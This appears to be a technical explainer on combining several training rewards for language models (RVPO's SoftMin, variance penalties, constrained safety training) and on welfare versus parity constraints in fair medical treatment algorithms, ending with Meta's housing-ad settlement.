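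One person's floor can greatly reduce the best possible total. In an extreme case, one person's values are the exact opposite of the population's average, so any model with a positive total harms that person. If everybody has a floor of zero, the best possible total is then zero, however many people are on the other side.

A person's apparently unusual values may be an estimation error. The annotators in the language-model data each answered at least 20 questions, from which the researchers estimated 15 values per person. With so few answers, someone who clicked at random could appear to hold strong, unusual views, and a floor would then give that person extra weight and everyone else less. A developer could set floors for groups instead, since a group's average values are easier to estimate. But a group's average can meet the floor even when one member receives nothing, as when two members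 receive 0.8 and 0 and the floor is 0.4.

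## Penalising uneven scores across training rewards

Developers often score a language model's answers on several counts, such as correctness, format, tone and safety, and train the model on the average. High marks for style can then make up for a failed safety check. Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026) call this problem constraint neglect in *RVPO*, which Apple first released in May 2026 and revised in October. Their remedy, Reward-Variance Policy Optimization, lowers an answer's score when its marks differ widely.

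Despite the method's name, its main version uses a formula called SoftMin, which does not compute a variance. SoftMin behaves like a variance penalty only when an answer's marks are close together. When the marks are far apart, SoftMin and a variance penalty can rank answers in opposite orders.

### From several marks to one score

The method builds on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to the same prompt and training makes the better ones more likely. With several rewards, developers usually add them up and then standardise the totals within the group. *GDPO* (2026) shows that this loses information. Suppose there are two answers and two pass/fail checks, and the worse answer fails both. If the better answer passes one check, the totals are 0 and 1. If it passes both, they are 0 and 2. Standardising turns either pair into −1 and 1, so passing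 both checks gets the same score as passing one. The GDPO method avoids this by standardising each reward separately before adding them.

RVPO keeps the separate standardising and replaces the addition. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, and each of M reward functions scores every answer. For each reward, the method subtracts the group's mean and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, Zⱼ, is the number of standard deviations by which an answer is above or below the group on reward j. SoftMin then combines the answer's M standardised scores:

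A = −(1/k) ln((1/M) Σⱼ exp(−k Zⱼ))

Finally, the method standardises these combined scores across the whole batch of prompts and adjusts the model so that answers with positive scores become more likely. A penalty keeps the model from moving too far from its starting point.

Suppose the model writes four answers, which get a style mark out of 10 and a pass or fail for safety:

| Answer | Style | Safety | Standardised style | Standardised safety | Average | SoftMin, k = 1 |
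|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | fail | 1.60 | −1.73 | −0.06 | −1.07 |
| B | 6 | pass | 0 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| C | 5 | pass | −0.53 | 0.58 | 0.02 | −0.13 |
| D | 4 | pass | −1.07 | 0.58 | −0.25 | −0.55 |

Averaging ranks the unsafe answer A above the safe but dull answer D, but SoftMin ranks A last. The parameter k sets how strict SoftMin is. As k approaches 0, A's SoftMin score approaches its average of −0.06, and as k grows without limit, it approaches A's standardised safety score of −1.73, the lower of its two scores. With M rewards, SoftMin is at most ln(M)/k above the lowest score, or 0.69 when M = 2 and k = 1. With those values, A's SoftMin score can't rise above −1.04 while its safety score stays at −1.73, however good its style is.

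SoftMin is the Kolm–Pollak formula with rewards in place of people and k as the inequality aversion. The total and the spread are therefore both measured over the standardised rewards of one answer, and maximising SoftMin is equivalent to maximising the sum of a concave function of each reward. The formula is also used outside economics. *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2021) applies it to the losses on individual training examples, where it ranges from the average loss to the largest one, and traces related uses in optimisation and sequential decision-making back to 1972.

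A month before RVPO, *C-MORAL* (Gao, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) used the same formula with k = 1 to train language models to improve some properties of a drug molecule without spoiling others. Before reinforcement learning, the model succeeded on 33.7% of molecules. Training on the plain average of separately standardised rewards cut this to 9.5%, and replacing the average with SoftMin raised it to 37.3%. Rescaling each property around its required level brought it to 47.0%. These results are for one model on one set of tasks.

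### How far it acts as a variance penalty

Montero and colleagues justify the word "variance" with a Taylor expansion. Write each standardised score as the answer's mean μ plus a deviation δⱼ. Taking the mean out of the exponentials gives

A = μ − (1/k) ln((1/M) Σⱼ exp(−k δⱼ))

When kδⱼ is small, exp(−kδⱼ) is approximately 1 − kδⱼ + k²δⱼ²/2. The deviations average to zero and their squares average to the variance σ², so the expression inside the logarithm is about 1 + k²σ²/2. Since ln(1 + y) is close to y for small y,

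A ≈ μ − (k/2)σ²

The abstract of the first version claimed that SoftMin "effectively acts as a smooth variance penalty". The revised abstract says only that a variance penalty approximates it locally, and the weaker claim is the correct one. The table compares SoftMin with the variance penalty that should match it, as one of two rewards rises and the other stays at 1:

| Rewards | SoftMin, k = 1 | Mean − ½ variance | SoftMin, k = 2 | Mean − variance |
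|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (2, 1) | 1.38 | 1.38 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| (3, 1) | 1.57 | 1.50 | 1.34 | 1.00 |
| (5, 1) | 1.67 | 1.00 | 1.35 | −1.00 |

SoftMin always rises when a reward rises, though each further increase adds less, whereas the mean minus the variance falls from 1 to −1 over the same improvement.

A standardised score of 5 can't occur in practice. With the 16 answers per prompt that Montero and colleagues use for most of their training, the highest possible score is about 3.9, and with four answers it is 1.7. But the approximation fails at much lower scores. Standardised scores are typically around 1 in size and the paper mostly uses k between 0.5 and 2, so kδⱼ is often not small. For instance, answer A in the earlier example scores −1.07 under SoftMin and −1.46 under the matching penalty.

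The paper also tests the explicit penalty as a separate method, with a coefficient of 1 for medical questions. At that coefficient, improving an answer on one criterion lowers its overall score if its score on that criterion is already more than half a standard deviation above its average across criteria. With a dozen criteria, most answers will exceed that threshold on at least one.

### SoftMin as a worst case

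A second way to write SoftMin explains why it never punishes a gain. Imagine an opponent who chooses the weights p₁ to p_M on the rewards so as to make the weighted average as low as possible. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. The opponent also pays a cost for departing from equal weights, measured by relative entropy, Σⱼ pⱼ ln(M pⱼ). This is zero when all weights are equal and ln M when one reward has all the weight. The opponent's problem is

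minimise Σⱼ pⱼ Zⱼ + (1/k) Σⱼ pⱼ ln(M pⱼ)

At the minimum, shifting a little weight from one reward to another must make no difference, so Zⱼ + (1/k) ln pⱼ has to be the same for every reward. This gives

pⱼ = exp(−k Zⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(−k Zᵢ)

Substituting these weights into the problem cancels the terms in Zⱼ and leaves the SoftMin formula. For the rewards (5, 1) and k = 1, the weights are 0.018 and 0.982. The weighted average is 1.07 and the penalty is 0.60, for a total of 1.67, as in the table. The penalty for moving the weights shrinks as k grows, so the weights stay nearly equal when k is close to zero, and nearly all the weight goes to the lowest reward when k is very large.

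*Quantum Tilted Loss in Variational Optimization* (2026) gives the same identity for training losses and uses it to place them within distributionally robust optimisation. *Improved Stochastic Optimization of LogSumExp* (2025) defines this approach as training a model for the worst data distribution among those close to a reference, such as the training sample.

Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, had already connected worst cases of this kind to variance. Their opponent has a fixed limit instead of a cost, and they measure the distance from equal weights by squared differences. Their subject is losses on training examples, but in terms of rewards the distance is

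D = (1/(2M)) Σⱼ (M pⱼ − 1)²

If the opponent must keep D at or below r, the worst weighted average is

μ − √(2r) × σ

provided that no weight has to go below zero. For (5, 1), the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 2. At r = ½, the formula gives 1, and the opponent has moved all the weight to the lower reward. A larger r changes nothing more in the true worst case, which can't be lower than the lowest reward. The formula continues down regardless, and at r = 2 it gives −1.

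Their limit produces a standard deviation. To get a variance, charge the opponent D/k instead of imposing a limit. The best weights are then

pⱼ = (1 − k(Zⱼ − μ)) / M

and the total is exactly μ − (k/2)σ². This matches the explicit penalty at every distance from the mean, but only if weights may be negative. A reward's weight drops below zero once it is more than 1/k above the mean, which is the point where further gains start to lower the score. For (5, 1) and k = 1, the weights are −0.5 and 1.5. SoftMin's weights are exponentials, so they are always positive.

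A companion paper, *Statistics of Robust Optimization* (2016), makes the same contrast for investments. A variance penalty punishes returns both above and below the average, whereas the worst-case form punishes only those below it. The paper also shows that the approximation holds for a wide class of distances, including relative entropy, when the limit shrinks as the sample grows.

The worst-case version appealed to Duchi and Namkoong in large part because it keeps a convex problem convex, while adding a variance penalty usually makes the problem non-convex and so hard to solve. RVPO doesn't gain this advantage, because training a language model is non-convex with either formula. The better reason to prefer SoftMin is that its weights are positive, which remains true in RVPO.

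### Which reward counts as lowest

The opponent uses standardised scores, so the "lowest" reward is the one on which an answer does worst compared with the other answers in its group. This may not be the requirement the answer fails most badly. If every answer in the group fails a safety check, they all get a standardised score of zero on it, and the check does not affect how the answers rank.

Suppose the four answers have the same style marks as before, but now only D passes the safety check. Its standardised safety score is 1.73 and the others get −0.58. Averaging ranks A first at 0.51 and D second at 0.33. SoftMin with k = 1 ranks D third at −0.43, behind the unsafe answers A (0.01) and B (−0.33). D's lower standardised score is now for style, and SoftMin limits how far its safety score can make up for that. SoftMin penalises a failed check less when most other answers fail it too.

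Weighting the criteria by importance doesn't correct this. In the medical training data, essential criteria have a weight of 1 and optional ones a weight of 0.3. RVPO multiplies each reward by its weight before standardising, but standardising removes the weight, so an essential criterion counts no more than an optional one. Montero and colleagues point this out and test applying the weights after standardising. In single runs with a 7-billion-parameter model, this made RVPO worse but helped GDPO, which ended at 0.213 on the medical test, slightly above standard RVPO's 0.204.

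### What the medical tests found

The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on medical questions. Each question had its own list of 5 to 17 criteria, and another language model judged whether an answer met each one. Training lasted 300 steps. Every 50 steps, the researchers saved a copy of the model, or checkpoint, and tested it on HealthBench, a benchmark for medical answers.

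At 14 billion parameters, RVPO scored 0.254 and GDPO 0.207, averaged over five training runs each. RVPO also averaged higher at the two smaller sizes, at both the best checkpoint and the last. The last checkpoint gives a fairer comparison because picking the best one after seeing the scores favours results that are high by chance.

The formula's strictness needs careful tuning. The researchers tried 11 settings of k on the 7-billion-parameter model, with one run each. Some kept k constant and others raised it during training. The table shows a selection, with the two extremes for comparison.

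| Setting | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| GDPO (k = 0) | 0.198 | 0.026 |
| k = 0.25 | 0.207 | 0.129 |
| k = 1 | 0.194 | 0.015 |
| k = 5 | 0.241 | 0.095 |
| k = 10 | 0.202 | 0.010 |
| k rising from 0.5 to 2 | 0.230 | 0.204 |
| k rising from 1 to 2 | 0.143 | 0.000 |
| Lowest reward only | 0.191 | 0.000 |

Most of these runs, including GDPO's, lost much of their peak score by the end. The pattern is too erratic to show an effect of k. Two schedules that both end at k = 2 finished at 0.204 and 0.000, and a constant k of 1 did far worse than either 0.25 or 5. The researchers chose the schedule from 0.5 to 2 because it held up best at the end, on the same benchmark they later used to compare methods. This could inflate RVPO's results at 7 billion parameters, even with five new runs. The 14-billion-parameter comparison is stronger evidence because it reused the smaller model's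 schedule unchanged.

The paper also gives a rule of thumb for k, which is to make the variance penalty equal in size to the lowest standardised score. In the runs the researchers analysed, the value of k given by this rule settled near 4.4, more than twice the highest value in the chosen schedule. They present the rule as a guide to the right order of magnitude.

For science questions they trained separate models and tested them on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions. The best schedule here raised k from 1 to 2, the same schedule that had collapsed in the medical sweep. The explicit variance penalty, with a coefficient of 0.5, often did as well as SoftMin:

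| Model size | Explicit penalty: best | Explicit penalty: last | SoftMin: best | SoftMin: last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 0.313 | 0.308 | 0.313 | 0.303 |
| 7 billion | 0.318 | 0.318 | 0.338 | 0.338 |
| 14 billion | 0.414 | 0.359 | 0.384 | 0.384 |

With 198 questions, each score has a standard error of more than three percentage points from chance alone. Each figure also comes from a single run, so none of these differences means much. A plain weighted sum of the raw rewards ended above SoftMin at 3 and 7 billion parameters (0.343 both times) and below it at 14 billion (0.338). The case for penalising unevenness therefore depends on the medical results. Using only the lowest reward was the least stable method at the largest size, where accuracy fell from 0.369 to 0.293 by the end of training.

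In single runs on the medical questions, performance rose and fell with no steady trend as the researchers varied the explicit penalty's coefficient. One might have expected the penalty to behave like SoftMin there too, given the approximation. Negative weights are a plausible cause of trouble at high coefficients, but the experiment doesn't separate their effect from ordinary variation between runs.

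RVPO's other setting was tool calling, in which a model must produce correctly formed requests to other software. This setting used two rule-based rewards instead of the long lists of criteria, had four answers per group, and kept k at 1. Standardised scores stay below 1.8 in groups this small, so the two formulas differ less than with 16 answers.

### Unreliable judges

A formula that gives extra weight to the lowest reward can also give extra weight to a faulty one. The noisy groups in worst-off training caused the same problem. Li and colleagues describe it for losses, where a positive parameter magnifies outliers and a negative one suppresses them.

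To measure the effect, Montero and colleagues corrupted the labels for the criterion on which their 3-billion-parameter model was consistently weakest. They then recorded how much weight that criterion received relative to an equal share, averaging each figure over five runs.

| Condition | SoftMin, k from 0.5 to 2 | Lowest reward only |
|---|---|---|
| No corruption | 1.01 | 0.92 |
| A quarter of labels flipped | 1.12 | 1.70 |
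| Half of labels flipped | 1.19 | 2.10 |
| A quarter of passes changed to fails | 1.06 | 1.17 |
| Criterion's priority cut to 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.30 |

Flipping half the labels at random leaves the criterion with no information about the answer. Its weight still rose by about 18% under SoftMin and more than doubled under the lowest-reward rule, because neither formula distinguishes low scores caused by a bad judge from those caused by a bad answer. The corruption changed HealthBench scores by less than 0.01 in either direction, which the researchers describe as no detectable harm at this sample size.

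The uncorrupted row is surprising for a method meant to protect neglected requirements. The weakest criterion received almost exactly an equal share of the weight under SoftMin and less than an equal share under the lowest-reward rule. Standardising probably explains this. When most answers fail a criterion, a failing answer scores only slightly below the group's average on it, so another of its rewards is usually lower. Random flips bring the numbers of passes and fails closer together, so failing answers score further below average and the criterion gets more weight.

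These tests used errors that were independent from one answer to the next. They didn't cover errors that a model can learn to exploit, such as a judge wrongly rewarding long answers.

### Diminishing returns for each objective

Roland Pihlakas, an independent alignment researcher, proposes an alternative that does not compare answers with each other. It passes each objective through a concave function before adding them up. He and two co-authors developed the idea in a peer-reviewed paper, *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2023). His research agenda of December 2025 combines diminishing returns with homeostasis, the biological principle of keeping a quantity near its proper level. For such a quantity, the function rises until the quantity reaches its target, then falls.

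This proposal and SoftMin are both concave sums, but they apply to different numbers. A sum of logarithms over raw marks gives a very low score to any answer with a safety mark near zero, whether or not the other answers in the group are safe. Like a variance penalty, a homeostatic objective lowers the score for some gains, but the decline begins at a target the designer chose for each quantity rather than at the mean, which depends on the other rewards.

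Gao and colleagues tested something close to this in a second version of their method, which rescales each property around its required level and takes the geometric mean of the results before comparing molecules within a group. The geometric mean ranks molecules as a sum of logarithms would. This version succeeded on 48.9% of molecules, slightly more than the 47.0% for the version that applies SoftMin to standardised scores. But someone has to specify a required level for every property, which is easier in chemistry than for the tone of a medical answer.

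### Training with explicit thresholds

A developer who can specify a required level for one reward can also impose it as a constraint. In 2023, Dai and colleagues introduced Safe RLHF, which trains a language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average harmfulness score below a threshold. Training alternates between updating the model and updating the multiplier on that score, which rises while the score is above the threshold and falls while it is below.

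The two adjustments can circle the solution without settling on it. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) illustrates this with a game in which one player chooses x to raise the product xy and the other chooses y to lower it. The solution is (0, 0). If the players start at (1, 0) and take steps of size 0.5, they move to (1, −0.5) and then to (0.75, −1), and their distance from the solution grows by 12% at every step. In problems like this, the average of all the positions may approach the solution, but a developer releases the last version of a model, not an average over its training history.

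They damp the circling by anticipating the next change. In their experiments, they replace the latest gradient for the multiplier with twice that gradient minus the previous one. They prove that an idealised version converges to the solution, and that a version for practical models gets close to it, under several assumptions, including that some model satisfies every constraint with some margin.

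In a small example, the model chooses between two answers. One has a reward of 1 and a safety score of −0.7, and the other has a reward of 0 and a safety score of 0.3. Average safety is at least zero when the model gives the riskier answer at most 30% of the time. The model starts at the best rate, 30%, and the correct multiplier is 1. Standard training oscillates around this point without settling, while the new method converges to it.

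Li and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 27,000 prompts, using the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. The new method met the safety constraint and ended with better safety than the standard method. The team chose large step sizes to make the standard method unstable, so the gap may be narrower with smaller steps.

A threshold on average safety does not ensure that each answer is safe. Suppose a model alternates between answers with scores of (3, −1) and (−1, 3) on two rewards. Its average is 1 on both, which satisfies any threshold up to 1. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (2024) uses a soft version of the worst-off objective, but it also evaluates a policy by its average on each reward, so its objective would not penalise this policy. RVPO combines the rewards within each answer. At k = 1,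 both answers score −0.33, while an answer with scores of (1, 1) would score 1.

Still, an auditor can check whether a threshold has been met. RVPO provides no such threshold, because its scores only measure how an answer compares with others from the same model at the same stage of training. Montero and colleagues leave a direct comparison between RVPO and constrained training to future work.

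## Equal error rates in medical treatment decisions

Most of the training methods for language models add up rewards and limit the spread of those same rewards. Research on fair algorithms often maximises one quantity while limiting the gap between groups in another, as when a lender maximises predictive accuracy but limits the gap in approval rates. Liang and Lu (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Social Welfare*, describe a small medical example in which a limit of this kind rules out the policy that is best for both groups.

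### Two ways to design a treatment algorithm

An algorithm decides which patients to treat based only on whether they belong to group 1 or group 0. The groups are the same size. Most people in group 1 need treatment and most people in group 0 don't. Liang and Lu don't specify the size of these majorities, but suppose both are 80%. The algorithm can't tell patients in the same group apart, so its designer can only choose what share of each group to treat, q₁ and q₀, and have the patients picked at random.

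One designer maximises accuracy under a fairness constraint. Two common constraints are

statistical parity: P(treated | group 1) = P(treated | group 0)
equalised odds: P(treated | need, group 1) = P(treated | need, group 0), and likewise for patients without the need

Under equalised odds, the groups have the same rates of false negatives (patients who need treatment and don't get it) and false positives (patients who get treatment they don't need). In this example the two constraints are equivalent. Everyone in group 1 has the same chance q₁ of treatment, whether sick or healthy, so either constraint holds only if q₁ = q₀.

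The other designer maximises welfare. A patient's utility is 1 if the decision is right and 0 if it is wrong. The welfare designer averages utility within each group, which gives U₁ = 0.2 + 0.6q₁ and U₀ = 0.8 − 0.6q₀, and then maximises a concave sum of the two averages:

½ f(U₁) + ½ f(U₀)

Liang and Lu justify this objective with the veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which someone chooses how to arrange society before learning who they will be in it. The more concave f is, the more that person fears ending up in a badly served group. With the square root as f, the main options score as follows:

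| Policy | U₁ | U₀ | Average of the square roots | Equalised odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat all of group 1, none of group 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.894 | violated |
| Treat a random half of each group | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.707 | met |
| Treat everybody | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.671 | met |
| Treat nobody | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.671 | met |

The welfare designer assigns treatment by group. With equal treatment rates, U₁ and U₀ always add up to 1, so a concave sum is largest when each is 0.5.

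If accuracy means the share of decisions that are right, the accuracy designer has no reason to prefer any one of the last three policies over the others, because each gets half the decisions right. Without the constraint, this designer would also treat by group and get 80% right. The disagreement therefore comes entirely from the constraint, which allows treating everybody, leaving the groups 0.6 apart in utility, but rules out the policy that leaves them equal.

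### Why inequality aversion does not close the gap

Treating by group gives both groups the highest utility they can have, so caring more about inequality doesn't move a welfare designer towards the accuracy designer. Any increasing f selects treating by group, and so does the worst-off objective, under which it scores 0.8 against 0.5.

Liang and Lu go further and write that the welfare lost under equalised odds grows as f becomes more concave, which is true for only some policies. Treating everybody is as good as an equal utility of 0.5 under the plain sum, 0.45 under the square root and 0.4 under the logarithm. But treating a random half of each group is worth 0.5 under every f, so its loss stays at 0.3.

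If the limit is loosened so that treatment rates may differ by up to ε, the designers still choose differently for every ε below 1. The share of right decisions is 0.5 + 0.3(q₁ − q₀), so a limit of 0.5 allows at most 65% accuracy. Each further 0.1 adds three percentage points until the limit reaches 1, where it no longer excludes anything.

All of this depends on averaging within groups before applying f. Under the treat-by-group policy, a sick patient in group 0 never gets treatment and a sick patient in group 1 always does, but the group averages hide this. Suppose the designer instead works out each patient's chance of the right decision, given whether that patient is sick, and applies a function from the power family to those chances. In group 1, the best odds of treatment, q₁/(1 − q₁), are then 4^(1/α), and group 0 is the mirror image:

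| Inequality aversion α | Share of group 1 treated | Share of group 0 treated |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| ½ | 94% | 6% |
| 1 | 80% | 20% |
| 2 | 67% | 33% |
| without limit | 50% | 50% |

Inequality aversion now moves the welfare designer towards equal treatment rates, although the two designers agree only in the limit. This version values each patient's chance of a right decision. If a designer looks only at final results, each patient scores either 0 or 1, so adding up any increasing function of the scores amounts to counting right decisions, which leads back to treating by group.

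### What the proposition claims

Liang and Lu's Proposition 1 extends the example to a wide range of designers. The accuracy designer may use any measure of accuracy, constrained by statistical parity, equalised odds, equal false negatives alone or equal false positives alone. The welfare designer may use any increasing concave f and any utility function under which different patients are better off with different decisions. Every such pair of designers chooses differently in at least one population.

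In the population the proof builds, the algorithm can again use only each patient's group. A share δ of group 1 is better off with treatment, and the same share of group 0 is better off without it. If δ is close enough to 1, the welfare designer's only best policy is to treat all of group 1 and none of group 0. The accuracy designer can't choose that policy because all four constraints require equal treatment rates.

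Maximising welfare does not always conflict with equalised odds at δ = 0.8. Suppose that missing a sick patient does nine times as much harm as treating a healthy one. Treating group 0 is then worthwhile if more than a tenth of its members are sick. At δ = 0.8, a fifth of them are, so the welfare designer treats everybody, which satisfies equalised odds. The conflict returns once δ exceeds 0.9.

The designers can still agree under the proposition. If 80% of both groups need treatment and the two kinds of mistake are equally harmful, treating everybody maximises welfare and meets the constraint. Chen, Hooker and Leben (2024), in *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization*, reach a similar conclusion for the power family, which justifies statistical parity or equalised odds under certain conditions but often requires departing from these criteria.

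One constructed population also does not show how often the two designers would disagree in a real hospital, where an algorithm can use symptoms and test results. If those revealed exactly who was sick, treating the sick and nobody else would give every patient a utility of 1 and satisfy equalised odds, but it would violate statistical parity whenever a larger share of one group was sick. Liang and Lu defend the narrower reading of their result, that the two approaches are not equivalent. A single population is enough to show this because, as far as they know, supporters of both approaches intend them for any population.

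### Decisions and their effects

A limit on the gap in utility would not reduce total utility here, because the welfare designer's policy has no gap. The problem arises when the objective adds up utilities but the constraint limits the spread of decisions, because equal decisions can have very unequal effects when one group has more to gain from them.

Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, make this point with a treatment that helps people who have a disease and harms others through severe side effects. They measure fairness with a method that Baumann and colleagues proposed in 2023, which gives a utility to each combination of decision and need, and then compares the groups' average utilities. The usual parity constraints are special cases with particular utilities built in. Here are the ones behind statistical parity, next to those in Liang and Lu's example:

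| | Utility behind statistical parity | Liang and Lu's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Treated, needs it | 1 | 1 |
| Treated, doesn't need it | 1 | 0 |
| Untreated, needs it | 0 | 0 |
| Untreated, doesn't need it | 0 | 1 |

Statistical parity therefore also limits the gap in utility between groups, provided that everyone benefits equally from treatment. This assumption is roughly true for job offers but not for surgery.

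*Signed Exposure* (2026) proves a related result about algorithms that direct attention to people whom it may help or harm. Suppose an algorithm gives attention to the most receptive 30% of each of two groups, and these recipients' average receptivity is 0.8 in the first group and 0.6 in the second. If the burden on a recipient is one minus their receptivity, the burden per group member is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 in the first group and 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 in the second. The second group bears twice the burden for the same amount of attention. The paper shows that requiring equal attention and requiring equal burden select different policies whenever the recipients' average receptivity differs between groups. In its calibrated data, equal attention reduced the total benefit by only 0.2 to 2.3%, so a constraint can have little effect on the total the designer measures and still distribute harm unevenly.

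### One formula for both designers

Liang and Lu write both objectives as a transformed average minus a measure of unfairness:

f(average) − h

For the accuracy designer, the average is accuracy, and h is zero if the constraint holds and infinite if it doesn't. For the welfare designer, the average is the mean utility, and h measures how widely utility varies between groups. If group g makes up a share p_g of the population, then

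h = f(Σ p_g U_g) − Σ p_g f(U_g)

Subtracting h from f(Σ p_g U_g) leaves the concave sum. Treating everybody gives the groups utilities of 0.8 and 0.2, with a mean of 0.5. The square root of the mean is 0.707 and the average of the square roots is 0.671, so h is 0.036. Like Atkinson's index, h is zero when the groups' utilities are equal and grows as they move apart, but it is in the units of f rather than a share of the mean.

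The two versions of h rank the policies in opposite order. Treating everybody scores 0 on the accuracy designer's measure and 0.036 on the welfare designer's, while treating by group scores infinity on the first and 0 on the second. Because the rewriting is an identity, it can't settle which designer is right, but it makes clear that they differ in whether h is based on decisions or utilities.

It also allows other measures, such as c times the difference in treatment rates. With this penalty, the accuracy designer treats by group if c is below 0.3 and equalises the rates if c is above 0.3. The penalty therefore can't reliably produce a policy in between, and a fixed extra weight on one group of language-model users has the same limitation.

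A designer can keep accuracy as the goal and put the concave sum in the constraint instead. Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, minimise prediction error while requiring a minimum level of welfare. In their experiments, this often also limited inequality between individuals. In the medical example, requiring the square roots to average at least 0.85 would exclude every policy with equal treatment rates.

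### Levelling down in machine learning

Treating a random half of each group, instead of deciding treatment by group, lowers both groups' utility from 0.8 to 0.5. In Parfit's cases, levelling down takes from the better off, but here neither group was better off than the other before the change.

Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, find the same kind of loss in the support vector machine, a common machine-learning method that draws a boundary between people who get a positive decision and people who don't. They limit how strongly a person's group is associated with their distance from the boundary, then count the positive decisions in each group as they tighten the limit. Tightening it slightly can lower the machine's score without changing any decisions, and tightening it further can take positive decisions away from one group without giving any to the other.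 In tests on the Adult data set, a standard collection of US census records, with women and men as the groups, both groups' welfare rose and fell as the limit tightened, and some "fairer" settings left both groups worse off than looser ones.

This does not show up in the multiplier on the limit, which measures only the loss in accuracy. However, Hu and Chen count every positive decision as a benefit. That suits loans better than medicine, where treating everybody would get a perfect score on their measure.

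A strict limit on the gap in utility can lower one group's utility without raising the other's, just as a Gini limit can waste gains. Suppose that 90% of group 1 and 40% of group 0 need treatment. If the algorithm decides by group alone, treating all of group 1 and none of group 0 gives utilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the highest each group can reach. This result maximises any increasing concave sum of the utilities. Requiring equal utilities would force the algorithm to deny treatment to 37.5% of group 1, which lowers that group's utility to 0.6 and does nothing for group 0.

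Wilms and Heitz look for policies that achieve the most for the decision-maker at each level of fairness. They find that when algorithms can tell individuals apart, for some measures of fairness, the best policy in a group is to select the people least likely to have the outcome the decision-maker is looking for. In a hospital, that could mean passing over the patients most likely to be sick.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell argued in 2023 that fair machine learning researchers don't do the measurement and reporting needed to justify levelling down. They propose minimum rates instead, which require groups with poor results to improve without requiring any group to get worse. Suppose the hospital must treat at least 30% of the sick in each group. Group 1 can keep its utility of 0.8. For every 100 people in group 0, the hospital now treats 6 of the 20 who are sick but also 24 of the 80 who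 are healthy, and the group's utility falls from 0.8 to 0.62. A minimum rate for decisions helps a group only if the algorithm can identify the people who benefit or if a missed patient matters much more than an unnecessary treatment. A minimum for utility wouldn't have this drawback.

### The case for parity constraints

Liang and Lu conclude that parity constraints need a justification other than the veil of ignorance, not that the constraints are misguided. One candidate is that people have a claim to equal treatment that doesn't depend on welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* gives the example of airport security, where everyone's bags go through the scanner even though some passengers are riskier, and many people see that as fair.

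In medicine, the more plausible claim is that equally sick patients should have equal chances of treatment, which is one of the two conditions of equalised odds. Sick patients in group 0 can object to the treat-by-group policy because it violates this condition. But the hospital could meet their objection only by deciding at random, which would give patients a 50% chance of the right decision. Anyone who knew only their own group would prefer the 80% chance they have under the treat-by-group policy. The objection is stronger when better tests could identify the sick patients in group 0 but nobody has paid for those tests.

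Other philosophers discussed in the encyclopedia defend comparisons of error rates as evidence of how much an institution cares about each group. Babic and Johnson King (2025) look at the ratio of false positives to false negatives. Under the treat-by-group policy, the ratios are at opposite extremes, since all of group 1's errors are unnecessary treatments and all of group 0's are missed patients. But the ratios, counted in patients, also differ when the hospital treats half of each group, at 10 to 40 in group 1 and 40 to 10 in group 0. Lazar and Stone (2023) object to a model that is less accurate for a disadvantaged group only if someone could improve it without unreasonably compromising its predictions for others. This condition doesn't require levelling down, and the treat-by-group policy meets it because it is 80% accurate in both groups.

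In *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024), Hertweck, Heitz and Loi offer a different defence. They argue that real systems always fall short of what each person should get under a theory of justice. On their view, group criteria test whether those shortfalls affect mainly certain groups, rather than describing a just distribution. In the medical example, each group has 20 wrong decisions per 100 patients, so the policy passes if both kinds of error are equally bad. If missing patients is worse, group 0 is harmed more. Hertweck and colleagues compare utilities rather than decisions, so their argument supports checking for differences between groups but not equal treatment rates.

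A more practical defence of equal error rates is that nobody has measured the utilities. The welfare designer's choice changed completely when a missed patient became nine times as harmful as an unnecessary treatment, and a hospital may have no reliable figure for that ratio. Limited data are also a problem. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) finds that errors in comparing the welfare effects of different algorithms shrink only with the square root of each group's sample size, so halving them takes about four times as much data. Estimation losses can also fall unevenly on the groups. But equalised odds doesn't avoid the data problem, because measuring false negatives requires knowing which untreated patients were sick. Choosing parity because the utilities are unknown still means acting as if particular utilities were correct.

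An auditor can check statistical parity from a list of patients' groups and treatments, so a breach is easy to demonstrate, as with other stated limits. Wilms and Heitz add a way to test whether a system is needlessly unequal, which matters where the law requires organisations to look for less discriminatory alternatives. In the medical example, a policy that gets 65% of decisions right needs a difference in treatment rates between groups of at least 0.5. If an auditor finds that accuracy and a difference of 0.7, the hospital could have been equally accurate with less inequality. The test requires only an estimate of how the probability of being sick varies within each group, not access to the algorithm.

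Parity targets are easy to check, but meeting one can be falsely reassuring, because an organisation can do so by offering less to everyone. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found a similar effect after a legal settlement. Meta's system reduced the differences it had to report but also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw advertisements for opportunities.

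## Court-supervised limits on how Meta delivers housing advertisements

Meta accepted a parity target for its housing advertisements in 2022, when it settled a discrimination case with the US Justice Department. Its auctions are still designed to pick the most valuable advertisement for each viewer, but a second program now adjusts the bids so that the people who see a housing advertisement are closer in sex and race to the people who could have seen it. In independent tests the mix improved, but the same budget reached about 10% fewer people.

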